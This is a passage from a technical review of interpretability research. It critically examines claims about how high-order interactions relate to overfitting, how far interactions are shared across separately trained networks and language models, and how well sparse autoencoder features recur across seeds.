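The claim that late interactions are overfitted rests on a separate finding about order. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou and colleagues averaged each interaction's effect over the training examples of a category, and separately over the test examples. To measure the similarity of the two sets of averages, they took the smaller value for each interaction and divided the sum of these by the sum of the larger values, counting positive and negative effects separately. If two interactions average 2 and 1 in training and 1 and 1 in testing, the similarity is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.67. In networks for handwritten digits, census data and television news, the similarity fell as the order rose. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues found the same decline in four image classifiers.

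High-order effects are also less stable. When Zhou and colleagues added small adversarial disturbances to the inputs, high-order effects changed sign more often than low-order ones. With random noise in the input, the variance of an effect grew roughly exponentially with its order, and they proved a version of this result for a simplified setting.

This instability makes the similarity scores hard to interpret. Suppose the outputs of two networks on every masked version of an input differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their single-part effects then typically differ by about 0.14, and their sixth-order effects by 0.8. If an interaction has an effect of 0.5 in one network, the other will almost never give it the opposite sign when it involves one part, but will about 27% of the time when it involves six. The larger difference at high orders comes only from the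 formula, because the noise in the outputs is the same at every order. Averages over a limited number of examples have the same problem. One could check for it by comparing two random halves of the training data. If the similarity falls with order there too, the decline between training and test data isn't specific to generalisation.

A network can fit wrong labels only by memorising them, so experiments with wrong labels avoid much of this difficulty. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on two image datasets with up to 30% of the labels wrong. Networks trained on more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions and learned their low-order interactions later. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues changed only 0.17% of the labels, then compared 100 mislabelled images with 100 ordinary ones in the same network. The network used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled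 images.

The result makes sense, because a network trained to label one particular 3 as an 8 must recognise that image by a combination of details that other 3s lack. It is good evidence that memorisation produces high-order interactions. But high-order interactions don't necessarily come from memorisation, since a correct rule may also depend on many parts of the input.

### Two networks trained on separate data

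A more direct approach is to test whether each interaction would also arise from other data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, proposed a way to do this without searching through large numbers of test examples. They train a second network on the test data and calculate both networks' interactions for the same input. An interaction of the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the second and has the same sign.

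Quanshi Zhang and colleagues applied this test to VGG-16. They divided the training images of Tiny-ImageNet into two halves with no images in common and trained one network on each half. After 256 epochs, the two networks shared the following proportions of the salient effects:

| Effects | Share that generalises |
|---|---|
| First order | Over 70% |
| Sixth order | 32.75% |
| All positive effects | 42.7% |
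| All negative effects | 31.6% |

After 8 epochs, most interactions were first or second order, and these already generalised well. This supports the claim that networks learn simple, widely shared interactions first.

We should expect some matches by chance, and a much larger share at low orders, so the drop from over 70% to about 33% is weaker evidence against high orders than it looks. With ten parts, there are only 20 possible first-order effects, counting AND and OR separately, and 420 sixth-order ones. Suppose that three-quarters of the first-order effects are salient in the second network, but only 5% of the sixth-order ones. With random signs, chance alone would then match 37.5% of the first-order effects and 2.5% of the sixth-order ones. These percentages are invented, but with numbers like them, the first-order result is about twice the chance level and the sixth-order result about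 thirteen times. A good part of the sixth-order effect recurs in a network trained on different images, so that part is not noise.

An unshared interaction isn't necessarily overfitted either, since the two networks may differ because of their random seeds as well as their data. Training two networks on the same half with different seeds would show how much of the mismatch seeds alone can produce. The second network is also an imperfect guide to which interactions generalise, because it can overfit its own half.

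### Decaying and spindle-shaped distributions

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, studied how interaction strength is distributed across all orders rather than looking at single interactions. They propose that generalisable interactions follow a *decay-shaped* distribution, with most strength at the lowest orders and less at each higher one, and that non-generalisable interactions follow a *spindle-shaped* distribution, with most strength at the middle orders.

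In image classifiers and a BERT model, the distribution of interaction strength across orders was decay-shaped at the end of the first phase, and the change during the second phase was spindle-shaped. But that change was an absolute difference, so it counts a loss of strength at an order the same as a gain. The strengths were also normalised, so a gain at the middle orders automatically lowers the share of the others.

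Cheng and colleagues then added random noise to the weights of well-trained networks in one experiment and adversarial disturbances to the inputs in another. In both cases the new interactions were spindle-shaped, and they grew stronger as the noise increased. These experiments confirm that noise has this shape, as the calculation for untrained networks already implies, but they can't show that other interactions with the same shape are also noise. The total strength at the middle orders will often be high simply because most of the possible sets are there.

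The shape also depends on how an analyst extracts the interactions. Zhou and colleagues used only AND effects, without searching for the sparsest split, and found more salient interactions at the middle orders than at the low ones in trained networks. Overfitting may explain this result, but a single large OR relationship could also have produced it, because most of the AND effects needed to express such a relationship are of middle order.

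To separate the two kinds of interaction in a real network, Cheng and colleagues fit a mixture of both shapes. The spindle is proportional to C(αn, m) for order m, where α allows for parts that don't interact. The decaying part consists of the fully trained network's interactions, with the high orders weakened by the matrix from the noise theory. The fit has four adjustable parameters: α, the strength of the noise, and a scale for each shape. When they added more noise to a network, the fitted spindle grew while the decaying part hardly changed, as expected if the method separates noise from the rest.

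They state that the method describes a general trend and can't guarantee that every interaction in the decaying part generalises or that every one in the spindle fails to. A researcher therefore still needs a test, such as the one with separate data, to find out whether a particular concept is overfitted.

### From two phases to three

The loss gap is a poor sign of harmful overfitting, because it can widen while a network is still improving. If the training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and the test loss from 1.1 to 0.9, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the network has improved on new examples. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in the second phase, where they report that test accuracy "still keeps increasing" and that networks learn generalisable and overfitted features side by side. A developer who stopped training at the start of the second phase would therefore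 get a less accurate network.

Yuxuan He and colleagues deal with this by dividing the later part of training in two, which gives three phases overall. In the first phase, the network loses many interactions that don't generalise and learns a few simple ones that do. In the second, it learns more complex interactions that generalise less well, and the test loss keeps falling but levels off. Only in the third are nearly all the new interactions complex and poor at generalising. The gap between training and test loss then keeps widening, and the test loss may rise.

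This version fits the evidence better because it accounts for useful complex interactions. It also weakens the original claim, because the appearance of higher-order interactions no longer marks when a network starts to get worse. The text of the short report doesn't name the networks or datasets behind the three phases. He and colleagues call the learning of non-generalisable interactions the "direct cause" of the loss gap. But the interactions add up to the output, and the loss depends on the output, so anything that changes the loss must also change the interactions. To show that particular interactions cause the gap, one would have to prevent the network from learning them and see whether the gap closes.

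Most of these experiments use networks that are small by current standards. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar phases in larger language models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families. It studies *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers continue to train a finished model on example answers for a particular task. The tasks were recognising emotions, legal reasoning and following general instructions.

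The interactions fell into three groups. *Preserved* interactions remain salient throughout fine-tuning, *removed* ones are present before it but not after, and *newly emerged* ones are all the rest. Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mostly of high order, their positive and negative effects almost cancelled out, and hardly any of them also occurred in a second language model. The preserved ones were mostly of low order, and in most cases the second model shared more than half of their total effect. After that, many new high-order interactions appeared, whose effects also largely cancelled out, while the gap between training and test loss grew.

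The definitions account for some of this contrast. An interaction that drops below the threshold at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as newly emerged from then on. Weak effects near the threshold will cross it by chance, and high-order effects fluctuate most. The removed and newly emerged groups should therefore contain many high-order effects of both signs, even if fine-tuning barely changed the model. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when they randomly changed the weights of image classifiers.

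The timing is harder to dismiss, because chance crossings alone would not concentrate the removals at the beginning and the new interactions later. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to repeat the sequence seen in small networks, although they start from a trained state rather than a random one. The 2026 fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues concludes from this that continued fine-tuning mostly adds overfitted patterns, and that large fine-tuning datasets may bring little extra benefit. A growing loss gap does not establish this, for the reason given above. Establishing it would require comparing the models' performance on new examples before and after the high-order interactions appear.

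### When the late interactions are the right ones

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the correct answer was a single AND interaction. They took a small network with ten inputs, each either on or off, and trained it to output 1 only when every input in a chosen set was on. The network learned the interaction directly when the set was small, but when the set was large, it first learned a mixture of low-order interactions, then moved to higher orders, and finally dropped the low-order ones.

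The noise theory reproduces this detour. If the pair in the two-part example has a final effect of 1 and everything else has an effect of 0, the formula gives each single part an effect of 0.15 and the pair 0.13 at s² = 0.25. At s² = 0.025, these rise to 0.22 and 0.46. Without noise, the single effects return to 0 and the pair's effect reaches 1. So the network first uses single parts as a rough substitute for the pair, and stops using them once it has learned the pair.

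Zhou and colleagues see the detour as a further reason why high-order interactions generalise poorly. But their training set contained all 1,024 possible inputs, so there were no unseen inputs on which to test generalisation. The network learned incorrect low-order interactions before the correct high-order one, so stopping training when high-order interactions appeared would have kept the errors.

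Parity (judging whether a count is odd or even) is similar, since any network that solves it must have interactions of every order. More ordinary tasks may also need some high-order interactions, for example when the meaning of a sentence depends on a negation, a condition and the two things they apply to. The order of an interaction is the number of parts the pattern involves, and the right number depends only on the task.

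Grokking complicates the link between late learning and overfitting. In grokking, which researchers have observed mainly in small networks trained on arithmetic, a network fits its training examples early but gets new ones right only much later, so it memorises first and learns the general rule last. None of the interaction studies above follows a network through this process, and their measure of complexity might not detect it. In a task such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder, only the two numbers vary between examples. If these are the parts, no interaction can have an order above two. A memorised table of sums and a general rule for adding would each need both numbers, because neither alone determines the answer, so the order of the interactions could not show which of the two the network had learned.

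## Do separately trained networks learn the same interactions?

We can test whether an interaction is an accident of one training run by training another network and looking for the same interaction there. This is more direct than looking at the interaction's order, which does not answer the question. The test is easier with interactions than with neurons or features, because an interaction is a set of input parts. {green, hand} refers to the same two words in any network given the sentence, whereas neuron 500 in one network has no obvious counterpart in another. Chen and colleagues could therefore compare BERT-base, which represents each token by 768 numbers, with BERT-large, which uses 1,024, without having to match the numbers in one network to those in the other.

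To compare two networks, the analyst has to use the same input parts and the same output for both. Language models split text differently. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*). Researchers therefore treat each word as one part and mask all its tokens together. It is harder to match the baselines, which are the representations that replace masked words, because each model has its own and one may represent a missing word better than the other.

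### Networks with other seeds and architectures

Li and Zhang compared pairs of small networks trained for the same task. Some pairs differed only in their initial weights and others in their architecture. For each input, they calculated what share of one network's salient interactions was also salient in the other. The share was between 50% and 95%, and it rose with the strength of the interactions. For random sets of the same sizes, it was usually below 5%.

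The rise comes partly from the way they set the thresholds. In network B, an interaction always counted as salient if its effect was at least 5% of the strongest one. In network A, they raised the threshold from 5% to 30%. An invented example with seven interactions shows what this does:

| Interaction | Effect in network A | Effect in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
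| 3 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 5% for both networks, each has five salient interactions and they share three, or 60%. If only A's threshold rises to 30%, A keeps interactions 1 to 3, all of which are still salient in B, so the share is 100%. If both thresholds rise to 30%, B keeps only interactions 1 and 6, and the share falls to 33%. A figure of 95% therefore means that one network's strongest interactions nearly always have at least a weak effect in the other, though they may not be among the strongest there. The measure also ignores signs, so an interaction can count as shared even if it raises the score in one network and lowers it in the other. The lower end of the range, where the thresholds are closer to equal, is a better guide to how much the networks have in common.

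The random sets are a weak comparison because they can include interactions of any order, whereas chance matches are most common at low orders. As an extreme case, suppose each network had 40 salient interactions among nine parts, each involving only one or two parts. Two random choices of 40 from the 90 possible effects would then overlap by 44%. A fair baseline would draw random sets with the same mix of orders as the networks' salient interactions.

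How much a seed matters probably also depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model on each of several classification tasks. Only the seed differed, which changed the order of the examples, which neurons were randomly switched off during training, and the initial weights of the final layer. They kept only models with equivalent accuracy, and only texts that all these models classified alike. They calculated importance scores for individual words, not interactions, and correlated each model's scores with the other models' average scores.

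The correlation was almost perfect when "John" marked one class and "James" the other. When a random word replaced the name in the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Explanations were also more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion in French articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the two kinds of abstract differ more clearly in vocabulary, although the tasks also differ in language and text length. Explanations can therefore differ even between models with the same data, architecture, pretrained weights and answers, and the overlap measured on one task may not apply to another.

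### Extracting interactions from several networks at once

Two networks may also seem to differ only because the search produced a different split into AND and OR effects for each. When Chen and colleagues extracted effects twice from the same network, the 100 strongest effects overlapped by at most 21%, for OR effects in BERT-large, and by as little as 11%, for AND effects in BERT-base. With ten parts, there are 1,024 possible effects of each type, so the lowest overlap was barely above the 10% or so expected from two random choices of 100.

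Their solution is to extract interactions from all the networks together. For two networks, A and B, the search minimises

Σ max(|I_A(S)|, |I_B(S)|) + α · Σ (|I_A(S)| + |I_B(S)|)

where both sums run over all AND and OR effects, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. The first sum charges only for the larger of the two effects. If network A has an effect of 2 for some set, network B can have an effect of up to 2 for the same set at no extra cost in that sum.

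Suppose network A's score rises by 1 if at least one of two words is present, and network B's score rises by 1 for each word present. A single OR interaction describes network A. Network B has two equally short descriptions, either one effect for each word or an OR interaction plus an AND interaction, because x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ OR x₂) + (x₁ AND x₂).

| Description of network B | Total effect in B | First sum for both networks | Shared interactions |
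|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate words | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| One OR and one AND | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both descriptions match network B's outputs exactly, so looking at network B alone gives no reason to prefer either. Joint extraction selects the one that shares an interaction with network A, which is a reasonable way to choose. But the method then can't show how much the two networks would share if the extraction didn't favor shared interactions.

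Chen and colleagues report that joint extraction makes the interactions slightly less sparse, so the method gives up some sparsity for more overlap and doesn't only use overlap to break ties. They also give the networks a common split into AND and OR parts and limit how far each network can depart from it. The overlap fell as they raised α, so the amount of overlap depends partly on that setting.

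For one film-review sentence, Chen and colleagues kept the 50 strongest interactions of BERT-base and of BERT-large. The two models shared 25 with joint extraction and 16 with separate extraction. Random choices would share about one, so the models clearly have something in common even without joint extraction. The extraction method can also affect the overlap considerably, since joint extraction added nine shared interactions.

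They also found that two image classifiers with different architectures, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, learned very similar interactions, and suggest that well-trained networks may converge on a set of "ultimate interactions" for a task. However, the task was to recognise handwritten 3s, which both networks did with 100% accuracy, and each image had only eight hand-selected parts. Such an easy task may leave little room for the networks to differ.

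### Few shared interactions, most of the score

The largest comparison of language models comes from Quanshi Zhang's group. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open models, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, on 20 sentences from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. They chose ten meaningful words from each sentence and explained the score of the same next token in both models of a pair. They extracted each model's interactions separately, which avoids the bias of joint extraction. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign.

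Most interactions were not shared. Each prompt had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 unshared ones. Since 2 + 78 and 22 + 58 both equal 80, Lou and colleagues seem to have kept about 80 interactions per model. Two models that each had 80 random interactions out of the 2,046 possible ones, with random signs, would share between one and two on average. The lowest count is therefore close to chance, and the highest is about 14 times the number expected by chance.

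Yet among the more advanced models, Lou and colleagues attribute between 61% and 77% of the prediction score to shared interactions. To calculate this figure, they add up the shared effects of a model, including their signs, and do the same for the unshared ones. The shared-score ratio is

|shared total| / (|shared total| + |unshared total|)

They average it over the prompts and over the two models in a pair. Because positive and negative effects cancel within each total, a large number of unshared interactions can contribute little. Suppose that a model has 80 interactions for a prompt:

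| | Shared | Unshared |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 10 | 70 |
| Positive effects | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 | 39 × 0.2 = 7.8 |
| Negative effects | 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 | 31 × −0.2 = −6.2 |
| Total size, ignoring signs | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Net effect | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Shared interactions make up 12.5% of the model's interactions by number, 26% of their total size and 71% (4.0/5.6) of their net effect. Most of the model's score therefore comes from shared interactions, even though most of its interactions are unshared. Someone who reads only that most of the score comes from shared interactions could easily think that the two models have most of their interactions in common.

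The ratio can also change while the amount of sharing stays the same. If four of the unshared effects in the example turned from positive to negative, the unshared total would be zero and the ratio would be 100%. If six turned from negative to positive, the unshared total would be 4 and the ratio would be 50%. In both cases, the two models would still share the same ten interactions.

Lou and colleagues consider the unshared interactions more like noise, because their effects largely cancel. But an effect that cancels another can still be necessary. In the diabetes example, a negative effect was needed to correct for overlapping clues. Effects that cancel on the intact sentence may also stop cancelling when a word is masked, because masking a word removes every AND interaction that contains it. A better test would be to predict the outputs on all 1,024 masked versions of the sentence using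 only the shared interactions.

### Are language models converging?

The ratio was higher for pairs of advanced models, even from different developers, than for older models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues infer from this that advanced models may converge on a common set of interactions. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from two pairs of models, in which interactions among one or two words were shared most. They followed Chen and colleagues' method for extracting shared interactions, so some of the overlap they report probably comes from extracting the interactions jointly.

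The models in these studies are not independent of each other. Most language models learn from large amounts of the same web text, which usually includes Wikipedia, the source of half the sentences. Two models that have memorised the same sentence would probably rely on the same words to continue it. Some models are also directly related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, which Lou and colleagues include in the advanced group alongside LLaMA3-8B, is a LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, not to predict the next word, so they may differ from the rest because of this task and not because they are weaker.

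The choice of target token also favours agreement. Lou and colleagues ranked all possible next tokens by their scores in each model and chose the token whose two ranks had the lowest sum. Zhang and colleagues used only tokens that both models ranked first. The comparison needs a common target, but these rules select predictions on which the models already agree. Using the word that actually follows in the text would also include cases where only one model is right. The result also covers only interactions among ten words per prompt.

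Lou and colleagues report no chance baseline for either the counts or the ratio. The ratio needs one because strong, mostly positive interactions will account for much of the score whether or not another model shares them. One baseline would be the share of the score from ten equally strong interactions, selected from one model without looking at the other. If that share were also around 70%, the ratio would be little evidence of convergence. Lou and colleagues also don't compare models that differ only in their seed, so nobody can tell whether 22 shared interactions out of 80 is a lot. Sharing 22 would be remarkable for models from different developers if two training runs of the same model shared only 25, but not if they shared 70.

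Chance agreement also tends to rise with ability. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain this with an existing measure of whether two models fail on the same questions. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each is right half of the time, they agree on only 50%. The correction is

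(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 91% of questions therefore score (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the models' probabilities and count different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

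This result, from a method that does not involve interactions, supports the idea that language models are behaving more and more alike. It also suggests a simple reason for the shared interactions, which is that models will share more of them as their outputs become more similar, including on masked text.

### Changing only the wording

If two models share an interaction, it should at least persist within each model when the prompt changes trivially. Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 open language models with multiple-choice questions, using the words of the question and the answer options as the parts. They changed only the surrounding template, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and compared the interactions that were salient under at least one of the two versions.

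When switching templates altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, as expected if the signs under the two templates were unrelated. Only 3–7% kept their sign and stayed between half and twice their original size. When the answer stayed the same, the interactions were more stable, but most still changed sign or changed substantially in size. In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

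To compare models, Qin and colleagues divide the difference between the two effects by their average size, then average the result over the salient interactions. The maximum score is 2, for effects with opposite signs. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had very unstable interactions by this measure, since a score of 1.27 for two effects with the same sign means that one is about 4.5 times as large as the other. Low-order interactions were the most stable, as in the studies of different networks, including the one in which two image classifiers learned from separate halves of the data.

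The template may not cause all of this instability. Chen and colleagues found large differences between two extractions from the same network and the same sentence, so measuring the effect of the wording would require repeating the extraction with an unchanged prompt. The source of the instability hardly matters for the comparison between models, however, because instability from any source lowers the measured overlap. Suppose that two models have identical interactions, but each extraction finds any given interaction only half the time. The second model's list will then contain only half of the interactions on the first model's list. If each extraction finds 70% of them, the overlap rises to 70%, even though the models are no more alike.

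Qin and colleagues found that larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive to the template. Some of the apparent convergence among advanced models could therefore come from more stable measurements. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released Pythia runs that differ only in their seed. Researchers could test this explanation by extracting interactions from several of these runs under several wordings, and measuring how many interactions two runs of the same model share before comparing different models.

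## Do internal features recur across seeds and architectures?

Two sparse autoencoders can produce different lists of features for the same network. Interactions have the same measurement problem. Researchers often don't distinguish whether two networks contain the same features from whether two autoencoders find the same features in one network.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Comparing two dictionaries first requires pairing their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

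Two dictionaries for a layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. In a set of nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

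The percentage depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), dictionaries with only 15 features matched at an average rate of 93.3%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports these results for three sizes:

| Features in the dictionary | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
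| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share falls, but the number of recurring features keeps growing. By the same reasoning, 30% of Llama's 131,000 features is still about 39,000. (The largest dictionary in the table also allowed 64 active features per token instead of 32, which tends to lower agreement.)

Counting recurring features can overstate how much has been discovered, because some of them are just single neurons of the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies a similar test to transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, in Gemma 3 4B. In most settings, more than half of the features shared between seeds were single neurons, and wider dictionaries added few new stable features.

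### Why a plane can recur when its axes do not

Suppose some of a network's activations lie in a plane, like positions on a map. One autoencoder learns four features for this plane, pointing east, north, west and south. Another learns northeast, northwest, southwest and southeast. Each can reconstruct any point exactly with at most two active features. For a point 3 units east and 1 unit north, the first uses "east" with strength 3 and "north" with strength 1. The second uses "northeast" with strength 2.83 and "southeast" with strength 1.41. The two sets of features span the same plane but have no direction in common. Since both reconstruct the points equally well, which set an autoencoder learns depends on the seed.

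The nearest features in the two dictionaries are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. All four features therefore count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, but none do at 0.75.

A penalty on feature strengths can determine which dictionary an autoencoder learns if some directions are more common among the activations. For a point 3 units due east, the first dictionary needs a total strength of 3, while the second needs 2.12 each for "northeast" and "southeast", or 4.24 in total. If most points lie along the four compass directions, the sparsity penalty will push a ReLU autoencoder towards the first dictionary. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty for extra strength, or for using a second feature if the total number stays within k. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU autoencoders agree more across seeds than TopK ones with similar sparsity, and that raising k lowers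 the agreement.

If the points are spread evenly around a circle, the penalty favours no particular direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle. The autoencoders covered it with 4, 8 or 24 features, depending on how many they had, and each increase slightly reduced the loss. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real networks.

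In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 features in a single plane and left the other 80 unrestricted. TopK autoencoders recovered the unrestricted features in nearly every run, but a feature learned for the plane reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The features that rarely recurred occupied fewer dimensions than the ones that nearly always did. The main directions of the rarely recurring features in one run also described those of other runs almost as well as their own. Different choices of axes within a shared region can therefore explain much of the disagreement between seeds. The region is large, though, with roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions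 by their measure. They also say they have not shown that every rarely recurring feature arises this way.

### What the recurring features do

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer, changing only the initial weights. They call a feature *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. Their comparison of autoencoder types includes these results:

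| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU autoencoder is more repeatable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Longer training reduces the share of unstable features in the TopK dictionary, but only up to a point. About 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

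To see which features matter, they removed random groups of stable features, then groups of unstable features four times as large. An unstable feature is active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for a stable one, so the larger groups more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mention substrings far more often than those of stable features (38.9% compared with 11.3%) and phrases far less often (4.1% compared with 32.0%).

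Stability also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which automatic descriptions often do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high-scoring descriptions. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a convincing label that a feature reflects something the network learned.

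This argument requires that matched features are the same, and a similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to differ by 45 degrees. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether matched features are active on the same tokens. In Pythia-70M, the median correlation between the activities of matched features was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So the 0.7 threshold is stricter than the angle suggests. Random directions in a 512-dimensional space almost never come near it.

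Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable across three seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256. With k = 256, most of the dictionary was hardly ever active, but only about 16% of the active features were stable either. Features with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred more often. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had closer neighbours 82% of the time. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose directions.

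### The most important features can be the least stable

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one raises the model's loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

They trace this to *massive activations*, extremely large values that transformers produce in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values cause a single direction to account for 70–99.9% of the variation. The direction is the same every time, but a TopK autoencoder can rebuild it in many ways. On a map, a point 10 units east can be described as "east" with strength 10, or as "northeast" and "southeast" with strength 7.07 each, whose northward and southward parts cancel. Removing "northeast" halves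 the eastward signal and leaves an error of 5 units south. The feature then looks very important, although it only cancels part of another feature. In four models, the part outside the dominant direction accounted for 88–100% of the damage from removing such features.

Two fixes support this explanation. Adding a penalty on feature strengths raised the share of recurring features among GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training, then adding it back to the output, raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

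The problem features make up only about 1% of active features, so the result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more as a group. Most of the seed dependence also remains after the repair, since agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

Delisle and Tan found the same problem in crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, where removing the dominant direction raised agreement among the top 50 features from 3–4% to 83–93%. Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to identify when important features begin to affect a model's output. It is worth checking that a feature recurs in a second crosscoder before treating this timing as a fact about the model.

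### Should agreement be a standard test?

The usual quality scores don't reveal disagreement between seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary autoencoders on GPT-2 along with *end-to-end* ones, which are trained to preserve the model's final predictions instead of one layer's activations. For every type, two seeds gave nearly the same sparsity and nearly the same loss when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. But the features of the purely end-to-end autoencoders differed greatly between seeds, so many different sets of features can evidently preserve the model's predictions.

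*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers routinely report agreement between runs. The proposed measure pairs the features from two runs one-to-one and averages the absolute cosine similarities. It needs no threshold, but very different sets of similarities can have the same average. For example, five pairs at 0.8 have the same average as four pairs at 0.95 and one at 0.2, though with a threshold of 0.7 all five pairs pass in the first case and only four in the second.

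The best TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M scored 0.80. This is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% for the same model, because the two figures measure different things. In Song and colleagues' data, about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and about 92% above 0.34. Paulo and Belrose required a similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, and they used a dictionary twice as large and a different layer.

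The two papers also disagree about which type of autoencoder is more consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK above ReLU, while Paulo and Belrose rank ReLU higher. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type, and averaged over all features, including many ReLU features that were rarely active and matched badly. Paulo and Belrose compared the types at similar sparsity. Later results from Gerasimov and colleagues and from Delisle and Tan also favour ReLU, so its greater stability seems fairly well established.

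Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Any two TopK autoencoders must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if no activation has two different descriptions with at most k features, reconstruction is exact and the data are varied enough. Real autoencoders leave some reconstruction error, and the first condition fails for k of 2 or more when more than two features lie in the same plane.

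In their experiments on artificial data, a dictionary with 160 entries for 80 true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. With spare entries, the runs learned different but equally good versions of the same features. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that the features are wrong. A method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would score 1, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right either.

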